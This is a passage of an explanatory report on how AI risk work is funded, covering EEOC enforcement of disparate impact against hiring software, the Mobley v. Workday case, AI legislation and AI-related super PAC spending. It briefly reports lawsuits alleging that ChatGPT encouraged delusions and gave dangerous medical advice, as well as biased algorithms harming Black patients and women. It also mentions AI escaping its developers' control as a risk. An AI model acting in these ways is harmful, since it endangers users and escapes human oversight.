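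Some groups will also refuse the money. METR, which tests AI companies' models, told Transformer that it accepts no money from those companies or their executives. The Tarbell Center, which publishes Transformer, refuses personal donations from employees of the leading AI companies. Both were on Alexander's list of groups that could use another $10 million. They could remain short of money while the rest of the field becomes well funded, which would make an independent donor's dollar especially useful to them.

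### What is known about the margin for present harms

No funder appears to have published estimates like Coefficient's for work on present harms, either of how returns changed as grants grew or of what an outside donor's dollar would achieve, so there is no marginal figure to compare with those for catastrophic risks. The lack of estimates is not evidence that returns are low. Coefficient has estimates because it chooses grants by trying to compare how much good they do per dollar, and a foundation that chooses grants another way may never make them.

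Humanity AI's open call could eventually provide some evidence on what extra money would buy. The money set aside for it would pay for between 10 and 133 projects, depending on their size, but the fund does not appear to have said how many groups applied. If a thousand did, most would be rejected, but their projects might be much weaker than the funded ones. Readers could estimate the value of another $1 million only if the fund disclosed how good the best rejected applications were and what they would have cost.

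Individual groups' budgets are even less informative. The Algorithmic Justice League campaigns against biased AI systems, and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) studies the technology's effects on marginalised communities. If either has a small budget, it may have turned away good projects for lack of money, or it may prefer to stay small. FAR.AI's announcement lists the staff and programmes that its new money will pay for. A similar list from DAIR would help a donor, although neither list would show how much harm the work prevents.

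Cancelled research grants are a more promising place to look for room for more funding. In April 2025 the US National Science Foundation, which pays for much of the country's academic research, began cancelling grants for work on diversity and on misinformation. A project that loses its money halfway through has already passed expert review, and may still have its staff and data. A donor could get the results of the whole project by paying for only the second half. Someone would first have to identify which cancelled projects dealt with harms from AI, and check whether a university or a court had already restored their funding.

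Money can also go unspent for a time in this field. Humanity AI's pooled fund may have started slowly because of a shortage of grantmakers like Coefficient's, or because shared funds take time to set up.

The new AI fortunes may also change what an extra dollar can buy in work on present harms. Anthropic has committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on the labour market, and says its Public Benefit Fund could help affected workers. The $200 million alone is twice the average annual amount of the Humanity AI pledge. A group that helps workers displaced by AI may soon raise money much more easily than one that investigates wrongful arrests based on face recognition, although both work on present harms.

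## How much protection is paid for by bodies that are not devoted to AI?

Groups that test AI models or investigate wrongful arrests often depend on grants for work on AI, so a count of AI philanthropy can include their money. Bodies with a wider job also protect people from AI risks. When a civil-rights agency investigates an employer's hiring software, it pays its investigators from its ordinary budget, and no list of AI grants includes the cost. Such non-dedicated funding, which is money given for a wider purpose that partly reduces AI risks, can make a problem much less neglected than it appears from a count of grants. It can also disappear without a visible cut, because an agency may keep its budget and work on something else.

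### General laws that apply to AI

The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces federal laws against discrimination at work on grounds such as race, sex, religion, age and disability. The laws apply whether a manager or a computer program rejects an applicant. In 2023, Chopra, Clarke and colleagues confirmed this in *Joint Statement on Enforcement Efforts Against Discrimination and Bias in Automated Systems*, on behalf of the EEOC and three other federal agencies. One, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, had already told lenders that they could not excuse a breach of the law by calling their credit software too complex. Another, the Federal Trade Commission, had made firms destroy algorithms trained on data they should never have collected.

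The Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024) extended the list to nine departments and agencies, whose work includes schools, health care and housing. By then the EEOC had published guidance on how using hiring software could break laws against disability, race and sex discrimination. Both joint statements were informational and created no enforceable rights, so they cannot show how much work the agencies did on AI.

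### How much of the EEOC's budget counts?

Congress gave the EEOC $435.4 million for fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025. The EEOC's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* (2026) divides this money by activity, such as investigation, mediation and litigation, and sorts complaints by the law they fall under. Its enforcement tables have no line for automated decisions. The document does mention AI as a tool for the agency's own staff, for example to help its lawyers review evidence.

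Counting the EEOC's work on AI therefore requires choosing a percentage of its budget. Attributing 1% to automated decisions gives $4.4 million, 5% gives $21.8 million and 20% gives $87.1 million. The last figure is close to the average of $100 million a year that the Humanity AI foundations promised. These amounts cover only one agency in one country, but adding them to the 2025 comparison lowers the share of money that went to catastrophic risks from 85% to 84%, 82% or 75%.

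The result also depends on which part of the budget the percentage applies to. About $65 million goes to discrimination cases inside the federal government and $30 million to state, local and tribal agencies. Counting only the EEOC's own private-sector investigations and litigation reduces the base to $309 million and the estimate to between $3.1 million and $62 million.

The EEOC could narrow the range by noting on each complaint whether software had screened, ranked or scored the worker, and by logging the hours that investigators, lawyers and statisticians spent on it. Counting complaints would not be enough, because some need far more work than others. If 1% of the 88,201 complaints the agency received in fiscal 2025 involved software, and those each took five times as many hours as an ordinary complaint, they would take up nearly 5% of the hours.

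Even these records would leave out some of the protection. A lawsuit over a written exam can establish that employers must justify any test they use, which also protects people screened by software. An analyst who counted only cases about AI would give the agency no credit for that.

### Why unequal effects matter for algorithms

American workers can prove discrimination in two main ways. Disparate treatment means an employer intentionally treated someone worse because of race, sex or another protected trait. Disparate impact means a rule, regardless of its intent, had unequal effects on protected groups and the employer could not justify it.

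The Supreme Court accepted the second theory in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* Duke Power had required applicants for some jobs to have a high-school education or pass a general intelligence test. Neither had much to do with doing the job well, and both disproportionately excluded Black workers. Lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that the workers did not need to prove intent. In 1991, Congress wrote the theory into Title VII, the main federal law on job discrimination.

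In a disparate-impact case, the worker must first show that a particular practice causes unequal results. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective practice with less unequal results.

Suppose a company trains a hiring program on records of employees who stayed for many years, and the program learns to mark down applicants with career gaps. It passes 500 of the 1,000 men who apply and 300 of the 1,000 women. The program has no information about sex, and nobody at the company meant to exclude women, so a claim of disparate treatment would probably fail.

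A claim of disparate impact could go forward. Under guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978, a group's pass rate usually counts as evidence of unequal impact if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Here the women's rate is three-fifths of the men's. The company would have to show that the scores relate to the job. The women could reply that the program works just as well without the data on career gaps, and that the company knew this.

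Without this theory, workers would have to find a person with a bad motive behind each biased program. Some programs do have one, since a manager can deliberately set software to reject older applicants. But many documented faults in AI systems, including those in the health-care algorithm that disadvantaged Black patients, came from data and design choices that didn't require harmful intent.

### A similar budget with less protection

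In April 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14281, directing agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. According to the National Law Review's *Final Impact?* (2025), the EEOC sent staff a memo on 15 September directing them to stop investigating complaints that rested only on disparate impact by the end of the month. Workers would receive letters by 31 October giving them 90 days to sue for themselves, according to Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers’ Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025). The memo allowed limited exceptions, and complaints that also alleged intent could continue.

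This happened to Leah Cross, an Amazon delivery driver who complained in 2023 that strict delivery quotas made it hard to use a bathroom during a shift, and that this hurt women more than men. The EEOC interviewed Cross in January 2025 and dropped the complaint that September. Cross sued the agency, but a federal judge dismissed the case in November. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2025), in *The EEOC Can Chart Its Own Path*, take the ruling to mean that workers cannot easily challenge in court how the agency handles its investigations.

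The EEOC also gave up resources it would need for cases about software. It removed its 2022 guidance on AI and disability, and Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports that the agency eliminated the jobs of many statisticians and labour economists. Those specialists help show whether an algorithm's results are unequal and whether a less harmful version would work as well.

The budget shows very little of this. The table combines figures from the agency's budget with staff numbers from Smith, Gambrell & Russell's *The EEOC’s FY 2025 Performance Report* (2026), a law firm's summary of official reports.

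| | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | $455.0m (fiscal 2025) | $435.4m (fiscal 2026) | −4% |
| Employees | 2,170 (start of fiscal 2025) | 1,809 (start of fiscal 2026) | −17% |
| Field attorneys | 186 | 159 | −15% |
| Complaints resolved | 87,219 (fiscal 2024) | 90,743 (fiscal 2025) | +4% |
| Policy on complaints based only on disparate impact | Investigate | Close, with limited exceptions | |

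The 4% cut cannot explain the loss of staff, because most of the departures came before it took effect. The EEOC's *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Justification* (2025) lists funding of $455 million for both 2024 and 2025. The two budget documents count staff as full-time equivalents over a whole year, and this count falls about 20%, from 2,246 in 2024 to a planned 1,803 in 2026.

The agency has asked for $455.5 million for 2027, slightly more than it had in 2025. If Congress agrees, someone who follows only the budget will see a full recovery, even if the agency still refuses to investigate disparate impact.

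The EEOC has kept working on other kinds of discrimination. In fiscal 2025 it recovered $660 million for 17,680 people, which EEOC (2026) calls its third-highest total in recent history. But its priorities have changed. Of the 94 lawsuits it filed that year on the merits of discrimination claims, ten concerned religion and only about two concerned race. Its stated priorities also include acting against diversity programmes it considers unlawful and employers that prefer foreign workers. Some workers may have more protection than before, but a person rejected by software with an unintended bias has less.

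Other changes have gone in the same direction. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau adopted a rule that removed disparate impact from its regulations on credit discrimination, so its 2023 promise to police automated lending now covers much less. In July the EEOC's commissioners voted 2–1 to propose ending a 1966 requirement that larger employers report their workers' sex and race. The agency considers the reports unnecessary and burdensome, according to *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (Greene, 2026). The reports cover employees rather than rejected applicants, so they could never prove that a hiring program was biased, but they could help investigators decide where to look.

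*EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (Colvin, 2026) reports that the agency also voted in October to withdraw its 2012 guidance on screening applicants by criminal record. The agency has also planned to withdraw its interpretation of the 1978 testing guidelines. An official agenda described by the National Law Review scheduled final action for November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027.

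### The constitutional argument

The administration argues that disparate-impact enforcement itself leads to discrimination. It makes this case in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion that the Justice Department wrote for the EEOC in June. The argument starts from the principle that the Constitution guarantees equal treatment, not equal results. Almost every job requirement affects some groups more than others, so an employer who may be held liable for unequal results has a reason to watch the race of the people it hires and adjust its decisions accordingly.

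The opinion's main example is New Haven, Connecticut, where white firefighters did better than others on a promotion exam. The city could keep the results and risk a disparate-impact lawsuit, or discard them and deny people promotion because of the racial pattern in the scores. The Office of Legal Counsel concludes that the government may not push employers into decisions based on race that the government could not lawfully make itself.

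The opinion allows some disparate-impact claims, but treats unequal results mainly as a clue to hidden intent. An employer would have to show only that a practice reasonably serves a valid business purpose, and tests and background checks would count as job-related unless a worker showed otherwise. The worker would also have to prove that the particular practice caused the unequal results, and identify an equally effective alternative that produces a smaller gap.

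The company with the biased hiring program would find this standard much easier to meet. It could argue that people with gaps in their careers might leave sooner, and would probably not have to show how well the scores predict good work. The women would also need to know enough about the program to propose a better one, but the company or its supplier may keep the details secret.

The opinion could also discourage companies from repairing biased software. It treats even a change that looks neutral as intentional discrimination if the purpose is to alter the racial balance, so a company that found a racial gap in its program's results might fear that retraining the program would be illegal. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the opinion complicates decisions about whether to keep testing for such gaps. But ignoring a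 known fault is also risky, because the opinion treats refusing to adopt an equally effective, less unequal alternative as a sign of bad intent.

In July, a group of former EEOC leaders published a reply, which Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarises. They point out that since 1964 Title VII has also banned practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, wording that does not require a motive. They say the opinion relies heavily on a 2009 concurrence by Justice Antonin Scalia, which no other justice joined, and that the opinion gives no evidence that the law pushes employers into racial decisions. They also call disparate impact "one of the few legal guardrails" against unjustified barriers in automated decisions.

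The Supreme Court has not settled the constitutional question. In 2009 it ruled against New Haven under Title VII without deciding it. In 2015 the court accepted disparate-impact claims in housing, but warned that liability based on statistics alone would raise serious constitutional questions. That warning gives some support to the administration's concern about quotas, though the court has so far responded to the concern by limiting disparate-impact liability rather than abolishing it.

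The critics have a stronger case about the opinion's authority. As the National Women's Law Center (2026) argues, a Justice Department opinion cannot change the statute or the court decisions that interpret it. Workers can still bring disparate-impact claims, but most of them have lost a public agency that would investigate such a claim for free.

### Private lawsuits and state enforcement

The best-known private case is *Mobley v. Workday*, against a company whose software many employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley was rejected for more than 100 jobs at companies that used the software, and alleges that it discriminated by age, race and disability. In May 2025 a federal court provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of people across the country. The proposed group consists of people aged 40 or over who had applied through Workday since September 2020 and been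 denied a recommendation.

HR Dive (2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin ruled in March that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age-discrimination law. Workday denies the allegations and says its AI tools are not trained to use or identify traits such as race, age or disability. That would be a good answer to a claim of intentional discrimination, but it is a weaker answer to disparate impact because a program that never sees an applicant's age can still use information closely related to it.

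Later rulings mostly favoured the applicants. *Workday must face nationwide discrimination claims over AI tools* (Miller, 2026) reports that in June Lin allowed nationwide claims under California law because Workday has its headquarters there. In July she refused to let Workday appeal the ruling on age claims early, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated.

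The applicants have had less success in getting evidence. On 29 May 2026, the court refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because the customers own it under their contracts (CDF Labor Law, *AI Hiring Litigation*, 2026). The court also let Workday withhold its own bias tests, because its lawyers had chosen the data and used the results to give legal advice. The applicants may be able to demand records from the employers instead, but there could be a great many employers. The court did order Workday to produce its own workforce reports, which are of the kind the EEOC wants to abolish.

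Private lawsuits use resources that a count of AI grants misses. Lawyers in such cases often invest their own time in return for a share of any award. AARP's charitable arm filed arguments supporting the age claims in *Mobley*, but because AARP is an advocacy group for older Americans, few analysts would list the cost as AI funding.

This kind of enforcement also has gaps. A lawyer whose pay depends on winning will prefer a large company with many possible victims to a small landlord whose software rejects ten tenants. The quality of the work varies too. Law360 reported that in January 2026 Lin said evidence suggested the applicants' lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel". The EEOC can take on cases that would not pay a private lawyer, so its retreat is hard to make up for.

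States can fill part of the gap. Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday’s AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action* predicts fewer federal cases about disparate impact and more from state agencies and private plaintiffs. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, so workers there don't have to prove intent. Colorado passed a law requiring users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, but postponed its start from February to the end of June 2026, and the law protects no one before then.

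State attorneys general can also use older laws. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company, over claims that its automated lending model disadvantaged Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants. The company did not admit wrongdoing. The case relied partly on disparate impact, a theory that the federal credit regulator dropped nine months later.

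The largest recent state cases concern other present harms. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026) reports that eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, after Florida sued in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not, especially for children, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI says it has strong protections for young users. The states pay for these cases from general law-enforcement budgets, which, like the EEOC's, seldom show how much goes to AI.

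### Spending that reduces catastrophic risks

A fair comparison has to count non-dedicated funding for catastrophic risks in the same way. Much of this funding is even harder to see because private companies spend it internally. The leading AI companies employ people to test models for dangerous abilities, keep them under human control and stop thieves from copying them. None of these companies appears to publish a full budget for this work.

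Even with such a budget, an analyst would have to decide what counts as safety. Training a model to follow instructions makes it easier to control, but also makes it a better product. If a company spent $10 billion a year on research, attributing 1% to work on reducing catastrophic risks would give $100 million, while attributing 20% would give $2 billion, more than Manifund's 2026 forecast for all the AI safety funders it lists.

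Companies also don't always deliver the protection they promise. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control AI much smarter than people. It disbanded the team in May 2024, and *Fortune* reported that the team had never received that much. An analyst who counted the promise as spending would have greatly overstated the work done.

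Government security budgets are easier to find. For fiscal 2024, Congress gave about $2.9 billion to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend American networks. It also gave about $1 billion to the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, which helps develop vaccines and treatments for health emergencies, and $825 million to Project BioShield, which buys medical supplies against biological and other attacks. Together these total about $4.7 billion, more than ten times the EEOC's budget.

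None of this money was mainly for AI, but some of it would help in an AI-assisted attack. A vaccine works equally well whether or not the attacker used a chatbot to make the pathogen. The same percentages that gave a range for the EEOC give a much larger one here:

| Share attributed to AI risks | EEOC, fiscal 2026 | Cybersecurity and biosecurity bodies, fiscal 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $4.4m | $47m |
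| 5% | $21.8m | $236m |
| 20% | $87.1m | $943m |

These amounts can move the 2025 funding share in either direction. Counting 20% of the EEOC's budget and 1% of the security budgets lowers the share for catastrophic risks from 85% to 77%. Counting 1% of the EEOC's budget and 20% of the security budgets raises it to 94%. Both calculations mix figures from different years and omit spending by companies, most civil-rights and consumer agencies, and every other country. Part of the cyber-defence money also belongs with present harms.

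Some governments also fund institutes devoted to AI, and a count of philanthropy leaves this money out. Britain gave an initial £100 million in 2023 to the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute. Congress allowed up to $10 million for an American counterpart in fiscal 2024. Full figures for what each institute spends on each risk are much harder to find.

The work of these institutes can change as well. In February 2025 the British government renamed its body the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Anyone who had split the institute's budget between present harms and catastrophic risks would have had to revise the split, even if the total stayed the same. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that year, with a new emphasis on helping industry and testing for threats to national security.

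Funding from bodies not devoted to AI also covers some catastrophic risks much better than others. Biological and cyber attacks threatened people long before modern AI, so governments already had agencies to deal with them, but no older agency had the job of stopping an AI system from escaping its operators' control. Work on that danger depends much more on AI companies, a few government institutes and dedicated grants, and could be short of money even if total funding for catastrophic risks is large.

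## Do public attention and regulation follow the money?

Donors can fund research on AI risks, but their money does not by itself produce public concern or new laws. Catastrophic risks received about 85% of the philanthropic money in the 2025 comparison, yet people say they worry more about AI's present harms, and American states seem to have passed many more laws about those harms. Funding shares also leave out money spent to block or weaken such laws.

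Public attention, law-making and political opposition each need a measure of their own, and all the obvious measures have faults:

| Quantity | Possible indicator | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public attention | Survey answers or web searches | People can worry about a risk, or look it up, without supporting any action |
| Law-making | Number of laws passed | A weak law counts as much as a strong one |
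| Political opposition | Election spending by opponents of AI rules | Many of the ads are about other subjects, and some groups hide their donors |

### Does talk of catastrophe distract readers?

According to the distraction argument, talk of AI catastrophe draws attention and money away from present harms. This could happen in more than one way. Someone who reads about extinction might stop worrying about biased hiring software, or a parliament might use its limited time on extinction and never address the software. These two claims need separate tests, because evidence about readers can't show what parliaments do.

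In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested how news headlines about AI affect readers. They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read headlines about its immediate effects on society, or about its benefits.

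The catastrophe headlines made participants more concerned about catastrophic risks without reducing their concern about immediate harms. Overall, participants were much more worried about the immediate harms than about catastrophe.

Because the experiments assigned headlines at random, they are good evidence about cause. But participants read only a few headlines in a survey. Someone who reads about extinction every week for two years might gradually lose interest in wrongful arrests, and a short experiment would miss this. Unlike a donor dividing a fixed budget, a reader can also worry more about one risk without worrying less about another.

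### Searches, followers and grants in 2023

An earlier test used data from 2023, when AI extinction first became a common subject in the news. GPT-4 came out in March. In May, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about the technology, and leading scientists and executives signed a statement on the risk of extinction. Towards the end of the year, an AI governance researcher whose own work was closer to the safety side checked whether interest in present harms had fallen.

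Google searches for AI ethics advocates and organisations had mostly held steady or risen. The researcher used a statistical model to estimate how interest in extinction risk affected interest in other subjects. When interest in extinction risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity usually varies), interest in copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations, but interest in the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3. Most of the other estimates were too close to zero to show an effect either way.

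The model makes the unlikely assumption that general interest in AI is the only thing that affects both searches about extinction and searches about other topics, such as copyright. A televised hearing that covered both extinction and biased software would increase searches for both, and the estimate could then wrongly suggest that talk of extinction helps campaigners against bias. If copyright lawsuits happened to arrive just after the extinction story had faded, the estimate could show a harmful effect that was only a coincidence of timing. Searches about copyright were 1.3 standard deviations higher after the burst of extinction coverage than before it, despite the negative estimate, so other causes evidently mattered more.

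Several critics of the AI industry also gained Twitter followers faster during those months. Three, Meredith Whittaker, Arvind Narayanan and Emily Bender, had sudden jumps around the time extinction was in the news. Some of the new followers may have wanted to hear why extinction was the wrong thing to worry about, rather than being interested in biased software.

Policymakers also continued to address present harms. President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, although President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and privacy. This evidence counts against the simplest version of the distraction argument, in which concern about catastrophe pushes everything else off the agenda. But the order might still have done more about bias if nobody had mentioned extinction.

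Foundation grants are closer to the claim about money. The Ford Foundation increased its yearly support for two of the best-known groups working on present harms:

| Recipient and date | Ford grant | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Justice League, 2021 | $570,000 over five years | $114,000 |
| Algorithmic Justice League, August 2023 | $1.33m over three years | $443,000 |
| DAIR, 2021 | $1m over three years | $333,000 |
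| DAIR, August 2023 | $1.1m over two years | $550,000 |

Foundations can take months to approve a grant, so Ford may have chosen these grants before the spring of 2023. The Humanity AI pledge of October 2025 partly answers this objection, because the foundations had more than two years to change their minds before making it. But neither the grants nor the pledge can show what the foundations would have given if the safety movement had stayed small.

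### Crowding out inside institutions

A more serious worry is that attention to catastrophic risks crowds out other subjects inside institutions. A legislative committee has limited hearing days, a ministry may have only a few officials who understand AI, and a summit has one agenda. If catastrophic risks take up this capacity, present harms may get less attention from institutions even though the public cares about them as much as ever.

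Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 fits this pattern. Three of its four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to catastrophe, while the fourth had to cover democracy, human rights, civil rights and fairness. The organisers argued that existing international and domestic processes were better suited to dealing with bias and misinformation. This division is sensible as long as those processes have enough staff and time.

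The British government later decided that its AI institute would not focus on bias, which is a clearer case of an institution dropping a subject. A survey of public concern would not have detected this change. But the government presented it as a shift towards national security and crime, so talk of extinction may have had little to do with it.

Whether one subject displaces another depends partly on whether the agenda can grow. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 18 witnesses at congressional hearings on AI in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. If 18 witnesses had talked about present harms in both 2022 and 2023, their share would have fallen from 100% to 14%, although Congress would have heard just as much about present harms. The report sorts witnesses by type of organisation, so it doesn't show how the subjects changed.

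Companies have become more prominent among congressional witnesses. Industry's share of witnesses rose from 13% in the Congress of 2017–18 to 37% in the one that began in 2025, while universities' share fell to 15%. Critics of the safety movement have long suspected that talk of extinction helps companies gain this prominence by making their executives look best qualified to handle the danger.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, examine that suspicion as part of a careful reconstruction of the distraction argument. The first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

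- it increases hype about AI and investment in it;
- it lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they call for self-regulation;
- it lets AI companies turn public discussion towards future risks;
- it leads politicians to focus new laws on future AI.

The second premise is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today. The conclusion follows from the two premises, so the dispute is about whether the premises are true.

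For each effect, a critic has to show that it is real, that talk of existential risk caused it, and that it draws effort away from present harms. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023. But Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation, because it attracted investors and also made people more afraid of what might come next. They add that extra investment could also pay for work on present problems.

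On the second effect, they accept that executives are prominent but note that academics, politicians and philanthropists also signed the 2023 statement on extinction. This reply is weak because the critics are asking whom politicians listen to, and a list of signatures shows only who holds an opinion. The witness counts suggest that politicians increasingly listen to companies. The reply about cause is better, because companies now build most of the leading models, and Congress would probably have called more company employees to testify even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

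Advocates for the two groups of risks can also disagree about what a law should contain. Licensing only a few companies to build the most powerful models might slow a dangerous race between developers, but it would also concentrate power in companies that many people in AI ethics distrust. Legislators would face this choice even if both sides had plenty of money and attention.

### Which risks do new laws address?

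American states passed fewer than 10 AI-related laws in 2020 and 150 in 2025, according to a Stanford HAI report. Congress passed 25 between 2016 and 2025, more than any other G20 legislature. Neither count separates laws on present harms from laws on catastrophic risks, but the state laws that the report describes deal mostly with present harms. They include Utah's rules for mental-health chatbots, California's rules for companion chatbots and Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. The clearest exception is California's SB 53, which covers developers of the largest models.

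Suppose 15 of the 150 state laws passed in 2025 were mainly about catastrophic risks. Those risks would then account for 10% of the laws and about 85% of the philanthropic money. The 15 is a guess, but the true number would have to be more than 75 for most of the laws to be about catastrophic risks.

One reason may be that present harms have identifiable victims, whose stories can persuade legislators without much help from foundations. States also have long experience regulating employers, lenders and products for children, but few state officials have overseen a system that might escape its developer's control.

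However, having more laws does not necessarily mean having more protection. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 and SB 53 each add one to a count, but they work very differently:

| | Take It Down Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Main risk | Intimate images published without consent, including AI deepfakes | Catastrophes involving the most advanced models |
| Main duty | Platforms must remove an image within 48 hours of a report | Large developers must disclose safety protocols and report incidents |
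| Other protection | Publishing the images is a federal crime | Protection for whistleblowers |

The Take It Down Act lets a victim demand that a platform remove an image by a deadline, and it is easy to tell whether the platform has complied. But the law covers only one kind of harm. SB 53 covers a much wider range of dangers, and it applies in California, where most of the leading American developers are based. But it does not stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, and its value depends on whether someone reads the disclosures and acts on them. Anthropic (2026), one of the companies it covers, argues that transparency alone is no longer enough and that governments need a way to slow or block the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe.

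Laws also need enforcement, which a count of laws does not measure. If the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the 48-hour rule, had nobody to investigate complaints, some platforms would probably ignore the rule. The retreat from disparate-impact cases shows that a law can stay in force while a public agency stops using part of it.

The counting rules add further errors. Stanford HAI includes a state law only if its final text contains the phrase "artificial intelligence", so it would miss a law that regulated the same software under the name "automated decision system". In its international count, it treats a large act with many AI provisions as a single law. The state total also includes Montana's "right to compute" law, which mainly limits the government's power to restrict people's use of computers and AI. Texas passed a broad-sounding AI act in 2025, but only after legislators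 removed most of the duties on private companies.

Some laws may also become weaker after they pass. In December 2025 the White House issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order made exceptions for subjects such as child safety and data centres. The count includes all these laws, but rules about children and chatbots may therefore be safer from challenge than SB 53 or Colorado's law on discrimination.

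### Money spent against regulation

Grants to advocates of AI rules are only part of the money in AI politics, because other donors fund efforts to defeat those rules. The largest such effort is Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates). Its main backers include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reported in February that the network planned to spend $125 million that year.

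The Leading the Future network wants one light set of national rules that would override stricter state laws. Citation Needed, a newsletter that tracks technology companies' election spending, notes that these laws include rules on consumer protection and liability. People harmed by today's chatbots or scams rely on such rules. If the network succeeds, it could therefore reduce protection against present harms as well as catastrophic risks, but a comparison of grants for the two would not reflect this.

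Its main rival, Public First, supports stronger safeguards. The network's nonprofit arm, Public First Action, had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

The $125 million and the $40 million that Anthropic gave Public First Action were meant for different uses, so their three-to-one ratio is a poor measure of how much more money the opposition has. Leading the Future planned to spend its money on elections, while Anthropic gave its money for public education and policy work and barred its use to influence elections. But the restriction may matter less than it seems. A group that had planned to spend $10 million of its general funds on public education could use Anthropic's gift for that and put the $10 million into campaigns.

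### What the networks spent on the midterms

Actual spending fell well short of the plan. *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) calculates from federal filings that AI super PACs on both sides had spent a total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats by election day, 3 November. Even if Leading the Future had spent all of that, it would have used only 63% of the $125 million. It finished with just over $20 million in the bank, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

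The filings do not capture everything. In April, Leading the Future and its affiliates said they had raised more than $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026), but by early July Citation Needed could trace only $75.8 million to the group's three super PACs. Some of the rest may have gone to Build American AI, an affiliated nonprofit that does not have to name its donors.

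The $79 million is gross spending. It adds money for stronger AI rules to money against them, so it overstates the effort to control AI. By early July, Leading the Future's super PACs, which favour lighter regulation, had spent $24.7 million, and Public First's, which favour stronger rules, had spent $20.8 million. Together they had spent $45.5 million, but the side favouring lighter regulation had spent only $3.9 million more than the other.

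Subtracting one side's spending from the other's is only a rough correction, because the two sides do not always spend on the same contest or get the same value for a dollar. Both did spend on the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. One candidate was Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for the most advanced models. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Bores and that Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, gives a slightly lower combined total of $21.3 million.

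On Stan's figures, net spending favoured Bores by about $7 million, but he lost. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated a prominent opponent without clearly gaining an ally. Leading the Future's attack on Bores also encouraged other wealthy donors to spend millions on his side, according to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*.

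Super PAC totals also omit direct gifts to candidates. By the end of March, Anthropic employees had given more than $880,000 to campaigns and OpenAI employees more than $300,000. Each person can give a candidate only $3,500 per election. But the campaign controls the money and can use it to hire staff or hold rallies, so a dollar given this way may well be worth more to a candidate than a dollar of super PAC advertising.

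Much of the super PAC spending had little chance of changing who would vote on AI laws. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Spending on safe seats can reward allies and produce an impressive record of wins. Leading the Future modelled itself on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network, which boasted that it had backed the winner in about 92% of its races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that Fairshake won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

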